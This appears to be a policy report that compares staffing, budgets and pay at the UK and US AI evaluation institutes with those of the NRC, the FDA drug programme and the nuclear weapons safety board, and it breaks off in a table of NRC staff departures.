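The NRC permanently stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. These resident inspectors have an office at the plant and can go almost anywhere in it without an escort. They watch the control room, follow maintenance jobs, read the operators' logs and attend the plant's daily meetings. They live nearby, so if something breaks at night they can get there before anyone from headquarters. The programme began in the late 1970s, and the NRC expanded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

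A resident inspector who spends years among the same engineers may come to see things as they do. The NRC therefore limits a posting to about seven years and then moves the inspector elsewhere. It pays for these moves from its personnel budget.

The 95 reactors share roughly 55 sites, so two resident inspectors at each would make about 110 people, or 8 per cent of the staff in the operating-reactor line. Specialists from four regional offices visit to cover subjects a resident can't handle alone, such as radiation protection or security, and engineers at headquarters help decide how serious a finding is. Residents see problems that no application can show, such as a pump that has needed three repairs in a year, but they need many colleagues to act on what they find.

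### The proposed cut for fiscal 2027

The administration has requested 2,606 FTE for the agency in fiscal 2027, which would cut the operating-reactor line by 104 FTE. That line would then have 13.4 FTE per reactor, or 17.1 with corporate support. The agency's total FTE would be 18 per cent lower than in fiscal 2018, and its budget 5 per cent lower.

Inspection and other oversight would lose 40 full-time-equivalent staff, because the NRC has reduced its standard inspection programme under the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear regulation. Licensing support and routine licensing actions would lose 30, partly because the agency expects fewer requests, and research would lose 11. Reviews of licence renewals would gain 14.

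Supporters and critics spoke in May 2026 at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee, argued that the NRC could complete more licensing work with fewer staff because Congress had made the process more efficient. She cited a recent licence renewal that took little more than half the time and cost of a typical renewal two years earlier. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the agency was adjusting its oversight to reflect the industry's high level of safety.

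Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the NRC was working well and credited its experienced staff. But he objected that people were leaving at an alarming rate while the agency took on more work than ever. He also criticised the proposal to cut the inspector general's budget by nearly a quarter when, in his view, the White House and the Energy Department were interfering with the agency.

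The NRC expects amendment and exemption requests to fall from 562 to 522, or 7 per cent, which is about the size of the cut to the operating-reactor line. But it also expects 16 requests to raise reactors' power output in fiscal 2027, up from three the year before. It has 11 licence renewals to review and is rewriting most of its regulations. Because harder requests are increasing while routine ones decline, the number of requests probably makes the cut look easier to absorb than it is.

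The cut to inspections is harder to judge. Plants may perform well enough to need less inspection, but their performance may also depend on how much the NRC inspects them. If the NRC has misjudged this, the mistake could take years to show and might only come to light through an accident.

The staff figures support Whitehouse's point about the inspector general less than the budget figures do. The request would fund 63 FTE in that office, five fewer than in fiscal 2026 but 13 more than the 50 it used in fiscal 2025.

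The NRC may already have fewer staff than its budget request would fund. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added 59. Congress had funded 2,921 FTE for fiscal 2025. If the agency started with about that many people, it had fewer than 2,500 by May 2026. It would then need to hire more than 100 people to reach even the reduced number in the request, and its staff per reactor in 2026 would be nearer 13 than 14.5. These estimates are rough because they compare people with FTE.

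Nieh acknowledged that departures had been above average, but said the agency was still fulfilling its mission by "working smarter, not harder". The NRC did issue several decisions early, including a construction permit for an advanced reactor, though an agency can lose expertise well before it starts to miss deadlines. Crowell was more worried about who had left, since the 510 included senior executives and subject experts.

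The same budget proposal would also give about 9 per cent less to the Energy Department's nuclear office, which promotes the technology, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* (2026). In April 2026 Congress still had to review and vote on the requests for both the office and the regulator.

### Counting FDA staff per drug application

The FDA spent $1,758.6 million and used 5,153 FTE to review human drugs in fiscal 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. These figures cover prescription drugs and biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies. They exclude generic drugs, food and nearly all work on medical devices. They measure actual spending and staff time, unlike the NRC's figures for fiscal 2026, so they need no adjustment for unfilled posts.

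The FDA counts applications in full application equivalents. An application that needs clinical data, meaning results from trials in patients, counts as one, and an application that doesn't need clinical data counts as half. In fiscal 2025 companies paid fees on 68 equivalents. They paid nothing on another 51.25, mostly because the drug was for a rare disease or the applicant was a small company with its first product. FDA staff have to review those too, so the total is 119.25. That gives 43.2 FTE and $14.7 million per equivalent.

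The number of staff per drug application depends a good deal on how applications are counted. The FDA's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* lists 157 applications filed and 143 approved in the same year, counting each as one whole application. Some of the approved applications had arrived in earlier years.

| Denominator, fiscal 2025 | Number | FTE for each | Spending for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full application equivalents that paid a fee | 68 | 75.8 | $25.9m |
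| All full application equivalents | 119.25 | 43.2 | $14.7m |
| Applications approved | 143 | 36.0 | $12.3m |
| Applications filed | 157 | 32.8 | $11.2m |

Counting only the 68 applications that paid is a mistake, because it attributes the work on the other 51.25 to them. The remaining three rows are defensible. The 43.2 has the advantage of giving less weight to simpler applications.

The number of applications also changes faster than the number of staff, so a single year's ratio is a poor guide to how many people a regulator needs. In fiscal 2021 the FDA had 4,461 FTE and 148.6 full application equivalents, or 30 FTE per application equivalent. The ratio therefore rose by more than 40 per cent in four years. Staff rose by only 16 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from a fall in applications.

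### One application from trial plan to decision

Insmed's brensocatib, a tablet for a chronic lung disease, is one example. The company applied in fiscal 2025, and the FDA approved the drug 8.0 months later, according to the agency's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. The drug received priority review, the faster track for drugs that could improve greatly on existing treatment. Such an application follows a fairly fixed course.

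FDA staff start work years before the application arrives. A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first submit its animal results and trial plan, and the FDA can put the trial on hold if it looks unsafe. Later the company asks for meetings with the FDA. The most important one usually comes before the large final trials, to discuss what evidence would be convincing. FDA reviewers can then point out a badly designed trial before the company has spent years running it.

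Once the application arrives, a project manager manages the schedule and specialists divide the material. A physician weighs the drug's benefits against its harms, and a statistician reanalyses the trial data. A toxicologist reads the animal studies, a clinical pharmacologist checks the dose, and chemists examine how the company makes the drug. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the clinics that ran the trials. Other staff check the label and the proposed brand name, since a name that resembles another drug's can lead a pharmacist to dispense the wrong one.

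A priority review of a novel drug should take about eight months and a standard one about twelve, including the initial 60-day check. The FDA aims to meet those deadlines for 90 per cent of applications. If the company submits major new material during the review, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months. The agency tries to tell the company which post-approval studies it will require, if any, six weeks before the deadline for a priority review and eight weeks before the deadline for a standard one.

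A senior official then approves the drug or sends a letter listing the problems with the application. The FDA's preliminary count shows that it approved 76 per cent of priority applications filed in fiscal 2024 at the first attempt, and 68 per cent of the others. A company that has fixed the problems can resubmit, and the agency aims to answer within two or six months, depending on how much new material the resubmission contains.

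FDA reviewers record their time, so the FDA can report the average labour per application. The fiscal 2025 averages were 7,849 hours for a novel drug or biological product and 2,922 hours for other new drug applications. Each average covers three years, because many reviews run from one fiscal year into the next. At 2,080 paid hours a year, the averages equal 3.8 and 1.4 staff-years. Paid hours include holidays, so a novel drug probably takes somewhat more than four years of one person's working time.

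Over an eight-month review, 7,849 hours equals between five and six people working full time. More people than that take part, and most also work on other applications during the review.

### Where the rest of the 43 go

In fiscal 2025 companies filed 75 applications for novel drugs and biological products and 82 for other new drugs. At the average hours for each type, reviewing them would take about 400 FTE, or 8 per cent of the drug programme's 5,153.

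Most of the other work also concerns particular drugs. The FDA oversees nearly 12,000 active files on drugs in trials and receives more than 4,500 meeting requests a year, according to slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). It also reviews supplements, which are requests to change an approved drug. In fiscal 2025 companies filed 280 supplements for matters such as new uses and 3,454 for manufacturing changes, or nearly 24 supplements for every new application.

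Staff also watch for side effects in drugs already on sale, review the studies that companies promised at approval, and test batches of some biological products. They published 40 guidance documents in fiscal 2025 and held 32 public meetings. The total also includes managers, lawyers and IT staff.

So 43 FTE overstates the work on one application by a factor of ten or more. But an agency with only 3.8 FTE per novel drug could not do the job, because its reviewers would have no guidance to apply and no earlier knowledge of the trials, and nobody would notice if an approved drug harmed people. The 3.8 figure is useful for estimating the work added by one more application, while 43 is closer to the number of staff the whole system needs for each product that enters it.

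The same caution applies to the NRC. Its 18.4 FTE per reactor are needed every year the reactor runs, while the FDA's 43 FTE per application is one year's staff divided by one year's new applications. Dividing the FDA's staff by the number of drug products on the market instead gives slightly less than one FTE per product. That count includes 2,781 approved products on which companies owed annual fees in fiscal 2025 and another 2,758 that were exempt or excepted. Different strengths of the same drug can count as separate products.

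### How the drug programme grew after 1992

Before 1992 the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications. Congress then passed PDUFA, under which drug companies pay fees and the agency commits to deadlines. Drug-review staff grew from roughly 1,300 FTE in 1992 to about 2,300 in 2000. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

More staff were probably the main reason FDA drug reviews got faster, but the fees also came with deadlines, and it is difficult to separate the effects of the two. Companies also had more reason to submit complete applications once they were paying for the review. The FDA credits the fees with earlier access to new drugs, though it said so at a meeting about renewing them.

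The programme kept growing after the backlog had gone. Its annual spending rose about 13-fold, from $135 million in 1993 to $1.78 billion in 2024. Prices roughly doubled in that period, so the real increase was around sixfold. The programme had about four times as many staff in fiscal 2025 as in 1992.

Applications grew much more slowly. The FDA filed 138 in fiscal 2013 and 157 in fiscal 2025, with a peak of 175 in 2021. Its other work increased much more, with active trial files rising by 51 per cent and meeting requests by 58 per cent between 2013–2017 and 2023–2024.

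Congress renews PDUFA every five years, and each renewal has brought new duties. The 1997 renewal shortened the review deadlines and added deadlines for procedures such as meetings. The 2002 and 2007 renewals funded more monitoring of drugs on sale. The version that took effect in fiscal 2023 contains more than 250 commitments besides the review deadlines, including pilot programmes, public workshops and better computer systems.

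The extra capacity has not removed the delays. The FDA meets most of its deadlines for reviewing applications, but in fiscal 2023 it scheduled only 74 per cent of its most urgent type of meeting on time, against a goal of 90 per cent. Companies ask for more advice when they expect to get it, so an AI evaluator that offered developers help before release could also receive more requests.

### What the 2025 layoffs did to the drug programme

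In spring 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. The drug programme's staff still rose that year, from 5,001 to 5,153 full-time equivalents.

An annual FTE total is a poor measure of a cut made halfway through the year. The federal fiscal year began in October 2024, so an employee who left at the start of June 2025 still counts as two-thirds of an FTE. The FDA also counts approved leave as time worked, so staff on paid leave before their dismissal may have stayed in the total. And the total measures time spent on the drug programme, so it can rise when employees move over from other work.

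Most of the increase was at headquarters, which gained 123 FTE, rising from 288 to 411, while the rest of the programme gained 29. Many headquarters employees do not record their hours, so the FDA derives at least part of their FTE from an average cost per person. Headquarters spending on the programme rose by less than 9 per cent, while its FTE rose by 43 per cent. A change in the assumed cost per person could explain much of that gap without any new staff. Reorganisation may also explain some of it, since one headquarters office disappeared from the count that year and another grew.

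The changes elsewhere were smaller but more relevant to reviewing. Staffing at the main drug centre fell from 3,528 FTE to 3,487. Within it, the Office of New Drugs, which employs most of the physicians who review applications, lost about 21. The centre for biological products gained 96, mainly in vaccines, gene therapies and statistics. The office that inspects drug factories went from 155 FTE on this programme to 128, a fall of 18 per cent. The department had said it would spare inspectors, so the fall may have been in support staff, or inspectors may have spent more time on other programmes.

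Under the current version of PDUFA, the FDA promised to fill 352 new posts over five years. It filled 100 in fiscal 2024 but only 24 in fiscal 2025, and vacancies rose from 38 to 58. Some of the 24 may already have worked at the FDA, because an employee who changes jobs within the agency can count as a hire.

Money does not seem to have been the constraint. The FDA collected more in fees than it spent, and its unspent balance grew by $117 million to $414 million. Fee-funded spending on operating costs other than pay, rent and shared services fell by a third, from $254 million to $168 million, which the FDA describes as a one-time reduction. The new administration also instructed the centre for biological products to stop modernising its computer systems, and the centre now only maintains them.

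None of this had clearly slowed reviews by the end of September 2025. The FDA was meeting eight of its ten review deadlines for that year's submissions, compared with all ten for the year before. It was missing each of the other two because of a single late review in a small category. But these results were incomplete, because 26 of the 30 standard applications for novel drugs and biological products filed that year were still under review and not yet due.

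## How large is the gap when all four bodies are measured in the same way?

The size of the gap depends mostly on what staff numbers are divided by. UK AISI has about as many technical staff for each leading AI developer as the NRC has for each operating reactor, but the NRC has roughly 40 to 70 times as many as UK AISI for each dollar its industry earns. CAISI has a fifth to a third as many technical staff as UK AISI, so it is further behind the NRC on both measures.

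### An assumed industry of eight developers and twenty releases

Nobody licenses AI developers, so there is no official list of firms or products to divide by. The calculations here assume eight developers and twenty major model releases a year. Both are round numbers that need checking.

Eight developers is close to the number that outside assessors cover. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, covered "the eight major AI companies globally" in its winter index (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025) and nine in the next edition (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). The scorecard in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as well as the large American companies, so a government that can only compel firms in its own country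 would have fewer than eight to deal with.

The number of releases is much less certain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test scores into one capability index and publishes each model's score and release date. Its table, which runs to 13 August 2026, lists 75 models from 13 developers released since 1 September 2025. Many of those are small, cheap versions that an evaluator could reasonably skip. A stricter rule is to count only the days on which a developer beat its own previous best score.

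| Counting rule, 1 September 2025 to 13 August 2026 | Releases | UK AISI technical staff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Models that took the overall lead | 7 | 14 |
| Days when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta beat its own best score | 20 | 5 |
| The same, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot added | 33 | 3 |
| Every model in the index | 75 | 1.3 |

The assumption is therefore slightly inconsistent, because twenty is right for the five American developers, but all eight developers made 33 such releases. Twenty suits a body that concentrates on American models, while one that tested all eight companies' models with equal care should plan for about 33.

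*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a lower number using a different rule. It counts models whose training used at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run to date, and its median forecast is 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The paper forecasts that far more models, between 103 and 306, will exceed the European Union's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by the end of 2028, with more crossing it each year than the year before. If a legislature wrote a fixed threshold into law, its evaluator's workload would therefore grow every year without any new legislation.

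### Three denominators

The table uses technical staff for the two AI bodies and the operating-reactor line, without corporate support, for the NRC. But the FDA's count includes shared staff, which makes its ratios somewhat too high compared with the others.

| Body and staff counted | Per firm or site | Per product decided on | Per $1 billion of industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: about 100 technical staff | 12.5 per developer | 5 per release | 0.9 |
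| CAISI: 19 to 30 technical staff (estimate, fiscal 2026) | 2.4 to 3.8 per developer | 1 to 1.5 per release | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| NRC: 1,380 FTE (fiscal 2026, enacted) | 14.5 per reactor; about 25 per site | At most 34 per new-reactor application (fiscal 2027, requested) | 35 to 59 |
| FDA drug review: 5,153 FTE (fiscal 2025, used) | Not calculated | 43 per full application equivalent | 10 to 11 |

The first column counts staff per developer for UK AISI but per reactor for the NRC. On those measures the two are nearly equal, and UK AISI comes out slightly ahead if the NRC's 314 supervisors and mission-support staff are left out, which lowers the NRC's figure to 11.2. But between 20 and 30 companies run America's reactors, so the NRC has roughly 46 to 69 people per company. Only a little over half of UK AISI's technical staff seem to do the kind of testing that classification needs, which would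 leave about seven per developer. The FDA has no entry because it charges fees by application and product, so its accounts don't provide a natural count of firms.

The gap is wide when staff are counted per product. The NRC has 34 FTE per application, based on the 306 it requested for new reactors in fiscal 2027 and the nine applications for permits, designs and licences itemised in its budget. The true ratio is lower if there are other applications. The NRC's figure is still fairly close to the FDA's 43, which is surprising because the two agencies have so little in common. UK AISI has five people per release. That is more than the 3.8 staff-years the FDA spends reviewing one novel drug, but UK AISI's five also do research, write the tests and advise ministers. The FDA's 43 includes staff who do the equivalent jobs, so it is the better comparison.

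### What the three industries earn

American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $23 billion to $39 billion at wholesale prices of $30 to $50 a megawatt-hour. Americans and their insurers spend roughly $450 billion to $500 billion a year on prescription drugs after rebates. Both estimates are too rough to show a 10 per cent difference, but they can show a tenfold one.

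The developers' revenue is harder to estimate because it changes quickly. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the OpenAI figure comes from an unnamed source. Four quarters at that combined level would total $108 billion. The companies' own annualised rates, about $50 billion for OpenAI in September and $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, add up to $115 billion.

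The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales, as iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. Investors who overlooked this difference put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), they added the company's reported 70 per cent growth to a base of $40 billion. The difference matters little here, because cutting Anthropic's third-quarter figure by a fifth would still leave an annual total of about $94 billion.

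The missing revenue from Google, Meta and Alibaba matters more. These companies also earn money from their models, but combine it with revenue from advertising, cloud computing and shopping. Smaller companies would add little, because OpenAI and Anthropic take 89 per cent of the nearly $80 billion a year that 34 AI start-ups earn, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. The revenue of all eight developers is probably well above $115 billion, so the last column of the table makes the two AI evaluators look better than they should.

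The NRC has about 40 to 70 times as many staff per dollar of industry revenue as UK AISI, and the FDA has 11 to 13 times as many. The FDA drug programme's spending equalled 0.35 to 0.4 per cent of drug sales in fiscal 2025. UK AISI's £66 million equals about 0.08 per cent of the two developers' annual revenue, and CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding equals about 0.01 per cent.

Measured against revenue, the gap would have been much smaller a year earlier. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a leaked prospectus cited by Business Today, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue that year at nearly three times as much. With combined revenue of about $18 billion, a hundred technical staff would have been 5.6 per billion dollars, about half the FDA's ratio. The gap has since grown sixfold because the companies sold more, so revenue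 is better used as a rough measure of how much is at stake and what the industry could afford to pay than as a measure of workload.

IFP uses a fourth denominator, total government spending. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That looks too high, because Britain's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of its roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending, and the same share of a $7 trillion federal budget is about $355 million. IFP may have started from a larger British figure. Both estimates are many times CAISI's actual budget.

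### What a staff-year costs

An agency's cost per staff-year is its money divided by its FTE. This is about $347,000 for the NRC (fiscal 2026, enacted) and about $341,000 for FDA drug review (fiscal 2025, spent). Both figures include costs besides salaries, such as contractors and travel at the NRC, and rent and shared computer services at the FDA. Pay and benefits make up about 71 per cent of what the FDA's drug programme spends from fees.

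The two rates are so close that comparing these regulators by staff or by money gives nearly the same result. At either rate, $100 million would pay for about 290 staff-years at a new American agency.

The $350,000 that IFP allows for each CAISI employee seems to match the NRC and FDA figures, but this is partly a coincidence. It is the top salary on the standard federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200, multiplied by 1.8, a ratio drawn from NIST's accounts. It leaves out the contracts, computing and other overheads that bring IFP's total to about $454,000 per employee, while the NRC and FDA figures include most such costs. If CAISI's cost per employee were as low as the NRC's, its $10 million to $15 million would pay for 29 to 43 people instead of the 22 to 33 estimated earlier.

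UK AISI is the exception. Its budget of £66 million (about $88 million) comes to between $750,000 and $800,000 per person if it has 110 to 117 staff. Grants to outside researchers and the cost of computing explain part of this high figure, and its total staff may be larger than the estimate. The NRC has about 25 times as many staff as UK AISI but only 11 times as much money, so the gap between them looks larger when measured by staff.

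### A nuclear body that only advises

Unlike either AI evaluator, the NRC and the FDA can refuse approval. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer match. This independent federal agency oversees the plants where the Energy Department builds, repairs and dismantles nuclear weapons. It inspects, reviews designs and sends recommendations to the secretary of energy, but it doesn't license the plants.

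The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $45 million and 120 FTE, about 80 of them technical. That is $375,000 per staff-year, again close to the figures for the NRC and the FDA. The board spent $42.6 million and used 112 FTE in fiscal 2025. It also requested $45 million for fiscal 2026, but Congress gave it $42 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026).

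UK AISI is therefore somewhat larger than the board, an established American safety adviser in a field where accidents could be very serious. CAISI has about a quarter to a third of the board's budget and perhaps 19 to 30 technical staff, compared with the board's 80. By this comparison, UK AISI is a normal size for its work, while CAISI is unusually small.

The board has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. It can demand documents, subpoena witnesses and hold public hearings. If the secretary accepts a recommendation, the law requires a plan to carry it out. If the secretary rejects one, Congress must be told, and the exchange is public.

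A recent case shows how such a body gets results without a veto. The board's staff noticed cast-iron fittings, which break easily in earthquakes, in new fire-suppression systems at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. In April 2024 the board advised the Energy Department to warn its other sites, and the department did so in January 2025. The staff then reviewed the specifications for other projects, and their questions led to the discovery of the same fittings in the design of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. The contractors removed the fittings from the design before any were installed.

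This worked partly because the board deals with a single government department that can't refuse it access and isn't racing a competitor. It was also slow, with nine months between the letter and the warning, which is longer than any model has led Epoch AI's index since GPT-4. A larger safety problem at Pantex, the subject of a formal recommendation in 2019, took until January 2025 to close, and some issues with one weapon were still open then.

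The board also keeps resident inspectors at five priority sites. Dividing its technical staff among only those sites would give 16 per site, but the board covers other sites too, so the real figure is lower. UK AISI's 12.5 technical staff per developer is in the same range.

### Britain's own regulators

British regulators are smaller than American ones, so the gap between AI evaluators and regulators is narrower in Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has about 700 staff, or 20 for each of some 35 licensed sites. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has about 1,300, though it also covers medical devices and runs a laboratory for biological standards. UK AISI has at least 110 to 117 staff in all, which makes it about a sixth of the size of the ONR and a little under a tenth of the size of the MHRA. In the United States, CAISI is about a hundredth of the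 size of the NRC.

### Objections to the comparison

Perhaps UK AISI and CAISI should be much smaller than a regulator, since they don't issue licences or inspect sites. The part of the NRC that most resembles UK AISI is its research on operating reactors, which had 99 FTE and $42.6 million in fiscal 2026 (enacted). UK AISI has about as many people and twice the money. That comparison and the one with the weapons board both suggest that Britain has roughly enough researchers to advise ministers. The larger ratios matter only if a government wants the same body to make binding decisions.

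The two regulators are also much older than UK AISI, which has existed for three years. The NRC did not start small, because in 1974 it took over the licensing work of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished. The FDA's drug programme had been reviewing drugs for decades before it reached 1,300 staff in 1992. Both have had a long time to take on duties, some of which may not be worth copying, and it would be odd if a new institute already matched them.

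The older agencies also have the advantage of knowing how to measure what they regulate. An engineer can calculate whether a pipe will survive an earthquake, but nobody has an agreed method for showing that a model contains no hidden backdoor. IFP describes testing for backdoors and for resistance to deliberate attack as an open research problem that could still use many more staff. An AI evaluator has to invent methods while it applies them, so it may need more researchers than a mature regulator of the same industry.

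IFP expects the tests, once built, to run for many years before they need major updates, so that engineers could move on to other work. That may hold for some tests, but one that the best model fails this year may be too easy next year. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Seven models took the lead between 7 October 2025 and 9 June 2026, which is about as long as the FDA takes to complete one priority review.

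Drug companies run their own trials, so AI evaluators that do their own testing should need more people than the FDA does for the same number of products, unless developers take over the testing. Testing AI does save some work, because software can run the same test on all twenty releases, whereas every new drug needs new patients.

A general-purpose model also raises more questions than a drug, because the FDA approves a drug for a stated use and the model has none. Each risk domain needs its own specialists. If each release needs testing in four or five domains, twenty releases a year would require 80 to 100 evaluations, or about one for each technical employee at UK AISI.

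The most awkward objection is that critics blame the NRC's own procedures for the slow pace and high cost of building American reactors. If they are right, its 14.5 staff per reactor is partly a symptom of the problem, and an AI agency that copied that ratio would risk the same delays. Politicians of both parties have taken the criticism seriously. The ADVANCE Act aimed to speed up regulation and capped the NRC's corporate support, which makes up 30 per cent of the fiscal 2027 request. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on reforming the agency, and the NRC now lists "reducing regulatory burden" among its priorities.

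People disagree about how much of the delay is the NRC's fault, since high interest rates, inexperienced builders and cheap natural gas also stopped projects. But if the critics are right and half the staff on operating reactors do nothing useful, the NRC would need only about seven people per reactor, fewer than UK AISI's 12.5 per developer. Even then, the NRC would have at least 19 times as many staff per dollar of revenue as UK AISI.

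## Can governments hire and keep people whom AI developers also want?

UK AISI has hired about a hundred technical staff at salaries far below those at AI developers, so governments can attract some people whom developers also want. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to publish turnover figures, so it is harder to judge whether these people stay. The best retention data come from the NRC, where staff left much faster than usual in 2025, probably only partly because of low pay.

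### Salaries and shares

The UK AI Security Institute says most of its job offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that £145,000, or about $195,000, was the most that anyone there below senior leadership could earn. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale is almost the same, at $195,200 in Washington in 2025.

Job advertisements are the best public evidence of what developers pay, because they give salaries for particular jobs. In May 2026, Anthropic was advertising for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* in San Francisco at $320,000 to $850,000 a year. The engineer would build autonomous AI systems, write tests for them and run simulated attacks, including hacking puzzles. UK AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team does very similar work. Anthropic has also offered £250,000 to £270,000 for an engineer in London to research the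 alignment and control of AI systems.

| Employer and post | Annual salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, below senior leadership (2026) | £65,000 to £145,000 | None |
| Top of the ordinary US federal scale, Washington (2025) | $195,200 | None |
| Anthropic, alignment research engineer, London | £250,000 to £270,000 | Extra; amount not stated |
| Anthropic, red-team research engineer, San Francisco (2026) | $320,000 to $850,000 | Amount not stated |
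| OpenAI, average employee (2025) | Not stated | About $1.5 million |

UK AISI's best-paid engineers therefore earn a little over half of Anthropic's London salary. An American official at the top of the ordinary pay scale would earn at least 64 per cent more in the San Francisco job.

Shares widen the gap much further, though how much is uncertain. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of about 4,000 employees in 2025. According to Quartz, the figure comes from financial projections that OpenAI shared with investors. A few very large grants could have raised this company-wide average, so a typical research engineer may well have received less. Staff also can't spend shares in a private company until they find a way to sell them. OpenAI's total stock-based pay comes to about $6 billion, nearly 70 times UK AISI's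 annual budget.

UK AISI could probably afford to match the salaries. If its hundred technical staff earn £105,000 on average, the middle of its range, raising all their salaries to £260,000 would cost £15.5 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, or about a quarter of its £66 million budget. Matching OpenAI's average share grant as well would cost about $150 million, more than the whole budget.

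CAISI has less room in its budget for higher salaries. Raising the pay of 30 technical staff from $195,200 to $320,000 each would take about $3.7 million of its $10 million appropriation, so the centre would have to employ fewer people. A higher pay ceiling would therefore do little for CAISI unless Congress also gave it more money.

### Ways around the pay scale

Both governments can pay some specialists more than the ordinary scale allows, or borrow them from other employers.

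| Route | Who may use it | Pay ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Technical allowance | UK AISI, for specialist posts | £145,000 in total, below senior leadership |
| Senior-level and scientific posts | Most US agencies, including NIST | $207,500, or $225,700 where the agency has a certified appraisal system (2025) |
| Excepted service | US agencies, for posts outside the usual competitive hiring process | Depends on the law behind the post; often the ordinary federal ceiling |
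| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | US agencies, borrowing from universities, other governments and some non-profits | Home employer sets the salary |
| 21st Century Cures Act | The FDA, for scientific, technical and professional posts | $400,000, the president's salary |

UK AISI splits each salary into a base and a technical allowance. At the top level the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The level below has the same base, so the difference in salary comes entirely from the allowance. The institute also contributes 28.97 per cent of the base to a pension. This adds about £21,600 at the top level, roughly half of what the same rate on the full salary would add. Because these posts need deep expertise in frontier AI, they are outside the Digital, Data and Technology framework, the civil service's pay scheme for computing specialists. The allowance has probably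 helped UK AISI to grow, since recruiting on the base salary alone would be much harder.

The American senior-level and scientific posts offer less. IFP recommends them for CAISI's senior researchers and team leads, but they pay at most $30,500 more than the ordinary scale. Someone on the highest rate would still earn $94,300 less than the bottom of Anthropic's San Francisco range. These posts may help CAISI keep scientists who already want to stay, but it won't often outbid AI developers with them.

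IFP also suggests hiring through the excepted service, which can be faster because the agency avoids the standard competition, but doesn't raise pay by itself. Nearly all NRC staff are in the excepted service, and the agency still struggles to compete with the nuclear industry.

Borrowing staff gets around the pay scale because the home employer keeps paying the salary, and the agency can reimburse some or all of it. An assignment under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lasts up to two years and can be extended to four. CAISI could borrow a computer science professor on a professor's salary, but not an engineer from OpenAI, because the Act doesn't cover companies. IFP treats these assignments as a stopgap. UK AISI also takes people on secondment, the British term for such a loan, but its advertisement doesn't give their number or pay.

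The FDA has the most generous of these powers, which Congress granted in the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016, when the agency had trouble recruiting scientists and doctors. A similar law would let CAISI offer salaries of up to $400,000, which is well inside Anthropic's range for a red-team engineer, but it would not let CAISI offer shares.

Yet the power to offer higher pay did not prevent a recent fall in FDA hiring. The agency had the Cures Act powers in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, but hiring for its new drug-programme posts fell by about three-quarters. A government-wide hiring freeze began in January 2025 and lasted beyond the end of that fiscal year, and the health department was laying people off. These events probably contributed more to the fall than pay did.

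### Unfilled posts at the FDA

The fees drug companies pay the FDA include money for extra reviewers when its workload rises. The FDA reports that by the end of fiscal 2025 its main drug centre had filled one of the four reviewer posts it created with this money. The centre for biological products added none that year. Four posts are too few to prove much, but they show that an agency can have money for reviewers and still have unfilled posts.

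The fees also include $4 million a year specifically for hiring and keeping scientific and technical staff. That is less than $800 for each person in the drug programme's workforce, but it would be enough to give $100,000 each to 40 people the FDA especially wanted to keep. An AI evaluator with a small retention budget would probably do better to concentrate it on a few specialists whose departure would leave a risk domain uncovered.

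### Departures from the NRC

The NRC lost 335 employees in fiscal 2025, or 12.4 per cent of its staff, and hired 105. In the previous two years, it had hired more people than it lost.

| Fiscal year | Attrition | Retirements | Resignations | Transfers to other agencies | All departures | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.8% | 119 | 23 | 44 | 189 | 107 |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 115 | 21 | 34 | 181 | 133 |
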